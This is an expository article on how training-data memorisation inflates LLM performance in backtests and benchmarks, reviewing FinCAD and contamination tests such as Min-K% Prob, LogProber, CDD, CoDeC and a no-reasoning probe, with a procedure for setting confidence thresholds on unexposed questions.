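Lookahead bias can make a trading system look profitable in historical tests even if it fails afterwards. Benhenda tested systems that traded five large technology shares in two six-month periods, during which holding the shares returned about 25%. A system using Llama 3.1 70B beat that return by 19.3 percentage points in 2021 but by only 4.0 points in 2024, after the model's cutoff. The test can't show how much of this decline came from the loss of memorized outcomes. It covers few shares and only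 two periods, and a simple rule that buys the shares with the worst recent returns, using no information about later prices, also did 10.8 points worse in the second period than in the first, relative to holding the shares.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the memory while the model is writing its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data for the decision. The other leaves the data out and includes an instruction chosen to trigger memories of past outcomes. FinCAD then combines the logits from the two prompts:

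adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with data − α × logit from memory

Suppose the data prompt gives "buy" a logit of 3 and "sell" a logit of 2, so "buy" has a probability of 0.73 between the two. The memory prompt gives them logits of 2 and 0, a larger lead for "buy", so memory could explain all of the lead under the data prompt. With α = 1, both adjusted logits are 4 and the probability of "buy" falls to 0.50.

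The difficulty is choosing α, the strength of the correction. FinCAD prompts the model to complete a sentence about how a share moved after a given date, and calculates the entropy of the probabilities it gives to "up" and "down". Low entropy doesn't always mean the model is recalling what happened. It may favour "up" for Nvidia on every date because it associates Nvidia with success. FinCAD therefore makes a strong correction only if the entropy for that company varies from date to date and is unusually low on the date in question.

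For Qwen2.5-14B, the correction lowered the final value of simulated investments in five large companies by an average of 45% for 2010–2020 and raised it by about 2% for 2025, after the cutoff. For Phi-4-14B, it lowered the 2010–2020 values by 19% and left the 2025 results unchanged. If the correction removes memory, it should change the earlier results more, as it did for both models. But this doesn't prove that the lost profits came from memory, because interfering with a model's decisions could also make it trade worse.

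The researchers also ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios on an S&P 500 fund and measured how well the ranking for 2010–2020 matched the one for 2025.

| Treatment of the 2010–2020 test | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Masked names | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later events | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

Masking and instructions made the historical ranking a worse guide to later performance, while FinCAD made it a somewhat better one. The improvement is fragile because it disappeared when Qwen2.5-14B was left out, and the evidence for it covers only one year, 2025. FinCAD can also damage other abilities. At a fixed strength, it lowered DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 21 percentage points.

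FinCAD would also fail if a model remembered a share's movements equally well on every date, because the model's entropy would be low but constant and FinCAD would subtract nothing.

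## How can one test whether a confident answer was recalled?

A confidence score can't show whether a model recalled its answer, so a tester needs other evidence. The tests below check for contamination or memorisation, which make recall possible. Most of them apply to a whole set of questions rather than a single answer.

| What the test examines | What the tester needs | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
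| Probability of the question's text | Token probabilities for the prompt | One text |
| Similarity of repeated answers | Text only | One question |
| Effect of an extra example | Token probabilities for the prompt | A set of questions |
| Accuracy without written reasoning | A way to stop the reasoning, and rewritten questions | A set of questions |
| Accuracy on changed or fresh questions | Text only, and new questions | A set of questions |

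A service that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens a model writes isn't enough for the tests that need them for the prompt.

### Familiarity of the question

A model should assign higher probabilities to the tokens of a text if that text was in its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test based on this idea, called Min-K% Prob. Words such as "the" get high probabilities in any text, so the test uses only the least probable 20% of tokens. It averages their log-probabilities and labels the text as training data if the average is above a threshold. In a ten-token headline, the two lowest token probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.04, which give an average log-probability of −3.9. If the model had memorised the headline, the two lowest might be 0.3 and 0.5, which give an average of −0.95.

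Shi and colleagues tested the method on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events. They counted articles from before 2017 as seen and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen. The method's average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. On book excerpts, using GPT-3, its AUROC was 0.88.

These results now look much weaker, because old and new articles also differ in their words. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts, without access to a language model. It identified 94.7% of the old WikiMIA articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones. The best published test that used a model identified 43.2%. The survey *SoK* (2024) found strong differences of this kind in six datasets.

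*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) took seen and unseen text from the same sources, and the AUROC of Min-K% Prob fell to 0.521 for the largest Pythia model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing models partway through training, when they had read only part of a shuffled dataset. Min-K% Prob scored between 0.489 and 0.502 on five Pythia models, and none of the six methods tested did significantly better than chance.

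The models in these two studies had trained on most texts about once. Duan and colleagues found that detection improves when a model trains on the same data repeatedly, so the test may still detect text that appears many times in the training data. But changing a few tokens made training passages look unseen, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the test tends to misidentify unseen text made of common words as training data.

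Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that tests for whether a text was in a model's training data can work if they pool evidence from many documents. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger tests can succeed, but these require training other models for comparison, which is too expensive for most users.

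LogProber, the method that Yax and colleagues proposed, was designed for short questions. It works as follows:

1. Give the model the question without its answer, and record each token's surprise, −ln p.
2. Sort the surprises from smallest to largest and calculate their running total.
3. Add up the running totals and divide by the number of tokens.
4. Take the natural logarithm. A result below 1 suggests contamination.

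(The paper's pseudocode appears to sort in the opposite order, which doesn't fit its explanation.)

Suppose a question has nine tokens with a surprise of 0.01 followed by one with a surprise of 3. The running totals add up to 3.54, so their average is 0.354 and the score is ln 0.354, or −1.04. If all ten tokens have a surprise of 2, the totals add up to 110 and the score is ln 11, or 2.40.

Yax and colleagues first compared well-known reasoning puzzles, such as the bat-and-ball problem, with newly written versions. Llama 1 7B had an average score of −0.40 on the old puzzles and 2.64 on the new ones. After they trained the model on the new puzzles and their answers, its score on those puzzles fell to −0.83. After ordinary training without the puzzles, the score was 2.98.

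LogProber failed on a model trained to produce the answers but not to predict the questions. The model became accurate, but it still assigned the questions low probability. This is a serious gap because instruction tuning often works this way. Training on the questions without the answers triggered the test, although accuracy didn't improve.

The threshold of 1 is also only a rule of thumb from these experiments. The score tends to rise with length, so a very short question can score below 1 without being memorised, for example if it has five tokens with a probability of 0.45 each.

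### Similarity of repeated answers

A model that has memorised an answer should repeat it nearly word for word. CDD, which Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generalization or Memorization*, generates one answer by greedy decoding and samples others at random. It then counts the token edits needed to turn each sample into the greedy answer. By default, it reports contamination if, for more than 1% of the samples, that count is at most 5% of the longest sample's length.

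CDD needs only a model's output text, and it can detect when a model was trained on a reworded version of the question. On models that Dong and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, its accuracy was about 0.71. Its AUROC was 0.76 for code and 0.85 for reasoning problems, compared with 0.57 and 0.70 for Min-K% Prob.

Dong and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to keep giving the same answer unless it has memorised it. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance of sampling the same 100 tokens again is about 0.6%. But if each has a probability of 0.999, the chance is about 90%. A model that is very sure of an answer it worked out can therefore look as if it had memorised it.

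As well as using MMLU, Yax and colleagues compared CDD with LogProber on 200 programming problems. They trained the model on half of the problems, repeating each one 500 times, and held back the rest. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. The table shows how often each method classified a question correctly, where 0.50 is chance.

| Learning rate | LogProber, MMLU | CDD, MMLU | LogProber, code | CDD, code |
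|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.00005 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.000005 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

CDD's failure on MMLU reflects its settings more than the model's confidence. The researchers cut each answer to a single character and drew 50 samples. With one-character answers, a sample counts only if it matches the greedy answer exactly, and a single match in 50 already exceeds the 1% threshold. CDD would therefore flag almost any multiple-choice question, even if the model were guessing.

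The results on code are fairer evidence that CDD misclassifies confidence as contamination. At the highest learning rate, CDD caught 95% of the training problems but also flagged about 69 of the 100 held-out problems. LogProber raised no false alarms in any of these tests, but at the lowest learning rate it caught only 13% of the MMLU questions and 1% of the code problems, despite the 500 repetitions.

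CDD can miss training data too. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) found that the answers of small, lightly fine-tuned models varied as much on training questions as on new ones. CDD worked only when training had gone far enough for the model to repeat its answers.

Yax and colleagues suggest combining a test of the question with a test of the answer:

| Question looks familiar | Answers are very similar | Possible explanations |
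|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model trained on both, or it saw the question and is confident anyway |
| Yes | No | The model saw the question without its answer |
| No | Yes | The model trained on the answer only, or it is just confident |
| No | No | Probably no contamination |

The last row is too reassuring, given how many training questions LogProber missed at the lowest learning rate.

### The effect of an extra example

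*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, a test for whether a model has memorised a dataset. It uses the effect that an example from the dataset has on the probability the model gives to the next item. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the example should make that item more probable, because it indicates what the item will be like. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can interfere with the memorised sequence.

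For each item, CoDeC calculates the average log-probability of its tokens, then puts another item from the same dataset in front of it and calculates the average again. The contamination score is the share of items that became less probable. Scores above 80% are a warning sign, and scores below 60% generally show no evidence of contamination. Testing 100 items is enough for a fairly stable result.

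In one example, a school mathematics problem about ticket prices made most tokens of an unrelated problem from the same dataset more probable for Pythia 1.4B, which had not trained on that dataset. A physics abstract from the model's training data made nearly every token of another physics abstract from that data less probable.

Across 13 models, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. But the unseen datasets were newer and often of a different kind, such as the researchers' own chat messages, so, as with WikiMIA, the result may partly reflect those differences rather than whether the model was trained on the data. Fine-tuning provides better evidence. When Zawalski and colleagues trained four models on individual datasets, the CoDeC score for each dataset rose above 90%.

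The test can't identify which items a model has seen. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, a Pythia model also got high contamination scores on MMLU questions it had never seen, because it had learned their style. A high score is therefore a reason to distrust a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model recalled any particular answer.

Some scores are misleading for other reasons. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a chat. Highly varied datasets can score up to 60% without contamination, since one item does little to help a model predict the next. A dataset full of near-copies gets a low score even if the model trained on it. Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models, including one too old to have seen the data.

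In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) compared two models' CoDeC scores on the MATH problems. Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% and the older Pythia-1.4B scored 14.9%. The gap suggests some exposure to MATH or similar problems, but CoDeC doesn't measure how many answers depend on that exposure, so the scores don't establish their conclusion that Qwen3-4B could solve much of MATH by recall.

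### Removing the reasoning

A capable model may solve a mathematics problem whether or not it has seen it before, so its final accuracy can hide memorisation. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, remove this cover by making the model answer immediately. Their Zero-CoT Probe ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning) has three steps:

1. Rewrite each question with a new story and new numbers of similar size, keeping the steps needed to solve it.
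2. Make the model answer both versions without reasoning. For a downloadable model, start its reply with "The final answer is". For a closed model, tell it to write only the answer.
3. Compare the results. If the model does clearly better on the original questions, it has probably memorised some of them.

The rewritten questions show how well the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Five people checked samples and judged 99% accurate and over 90% as difficult as the originals.

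Lan and colleagues tested two models on MATH problems from their training data and on GSM1K, a set of problems published after both models' training cutoffs. The table shows accuracy without reasoning.

| Model and problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | Not tested | 18.3% |
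| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | Not tested | 22.2% |

Rewording alone removed only part of the advantage on MATH, so the test can catch contamination that a word-for-word search would miss. There was no such advantage on the fresh problems.

When Qwen2.5-Math could reason before answering, it solved 95.8% of familiar GSM8K problems and 96.2% of versions with new numbers. The average probability of the right answer's first token was 0.895 for the originals and 0.888 for the new versions. Token probabilities measured after reasoning therefore showed almost no sign of the contamination.

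The probe turns the p-value of the difference, p, into a score called Contamination Confidence. When p is below about 0.37:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

C = B / (B + 1)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a score, C, of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. If contamination was as likely as not before the test, C is an upper limit on its probability afterwards, which may be much lower. The paper also presents C as a measure of severity, but C depends heavily on sample size. For one contaminated model, a gap of 10 percentage points gave a score of 0.578 with 50 questions and 1.000 with 1,000.

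GPT-4o scored 0.984 on the MATH-500 test. Its accuracy there was 38.0% on the original questions and 32.9% on the rewritten ones. GPT-5.1 scored close to 0.55, but Lan and colleagues don't treat this as evidence about its training data.

Testers with access to token probabilities may need only 50 to 100 questions for a clear result, compared with roughly 200 to 500 if they use accuracy alone. The current method for rewriting questions works only for problems with numbers, and a closed model may reason even when instructed not to. Developers also can't apply the probe cleanly to models whose reasoning they can't turn off, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

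### Changed and fresh questions

A simpler approach is to reword questions and see whether accuracy falls. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models this way on 100 MMLU questions. They used GPT-4o to write two new versions of each question: a paraphrase, and a version that described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it.

Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 69.8% on the paraphrases, while GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. The paraphrases may have been easier for GPT-4o to interpret because they were in its own wording. With so few questions, differences of several points can also be due to chance.

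A fall in accuracy doesn't prove recall, because the new wording may be harder or less clear. Testing both versions on a model too old to have seen the originals would help separate these explanations. If its accuracy falls as much, the new wording is probably the cause. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out recall either, since a model may recognise a paraphrase, as the MATH results show.

Reddy and Karmakar also hid either a wrong answer option or a word in the question and asked the models to supply it. They flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, which is probably far too high. Models filled in the missing word correctly 47.4% of the time, but language models learn to predict words from context. The models reproduced the exact wording of a hidden wrong option 14.2% of the time, which is better evidence of memorisation because a wrong option is harder to guess from the rest of the question.

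One can also change a question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Senatorov and colleagues did this to GSM8K by giving the symbols +, −, × and ÷ new meanings in each problem. A model that still confidently gives the original answer is probably relying on memory, although it may instead have ignored the new definitions.

Asking about events after the model's training cutoff is the most direct way to rule out recall. The tester needs only the model's text output, but must turn off web search.

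It is hard to find new questions that otherwise resemble the old ones. WikiMIA shows how easily texts separated by date can differ in other ways too. A question published after the cutoff can also be a copy of an older one.

### Setting a confidence threshold

A developer who wants to use a confidence threshold only needs to check whether answers with the same score are correct equally often on questions the model may have seen and questions it hasn't. This doesn't require proving that any particular answer was recalled.

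1. Collect questions with known answers, including as many as possible from after the training cutoff.
2. Split them by likely exposure before looking at the confidence scores. Use dates where possible. For older questions, a web search can help, and so can asking the model for the outcome when the prompt gives only a name and a date. Leave doubtful cases out of the unexposed group.
3. Compare accuracy at equal confidence, for example among answers scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in each group.
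4. Set the threshold using only the unexposed group.
5. Check it on other unexposed questions that played no part in choosing it.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues made a comparison like the third step, using Min-K% Prob of the prompt to measure exposure. They found that Llama's forecasts predicted share returns more strongly when the prompt looked familiar, even after adjusting for the first token's probability. The comparison is the right one, but given later results on Min-K% Prob, this is weak evidence about exposure.

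Suppose a developer wants at least 90% of accepted answers to be right and has 500 questions in each group. The table shows invented results.

| Threshold | Right, exposed | Right, both groups together | Right, unexposed | Unexposed questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 83% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 92% | 85% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 30% |

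With only the exposed questions, the developer would conclude that no threshold was needed, and 27% of the answers to new questions would be wrong. Using both groups together would lead to a threshold of 0.95 and an error rate of 15%. Using the unexposed group alone shows that the threshold has to be 0.99, and at that threshold the system answers just 30% of new questions.

Remembered questions make the threshold too lenient because they raise accuracy at every score. If w is the exposed group's share of the accepted answers, then:

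overall accuracy = w × exposed accuracy + (1 − w) × unexposed accuracy

The developer looks for the lowest threshold at which overall accuracy reaches the target of 90%. If exposed answers are right more often than unexposed ones, that threshold is too low for the unexposed answers to reach 90%. Recalibrating the scores on the same mixed questions has the same fault.

The unexposed group also needs to be large enough. At a threshold of 0.99, the 92% in the table comes from 150 answers and has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below 90%. With 600 accepted answers, the standard error would be 1.1 points.

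A gap between the groups could also mean that the newer questions are harder. A model with a cutoff before both groups can help check this, because recall can't explain a gap in its results. The threshold should still come from the unexposed group if those questions resemble the ones users will ask, but the exposed group is the better guide if users will mostly ask about established facts that the model has read about.

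The developer should repeat the process whenever the model changes. A new version may have a later training cutoff, so it may have trained on questions that were fresh for the previous version.
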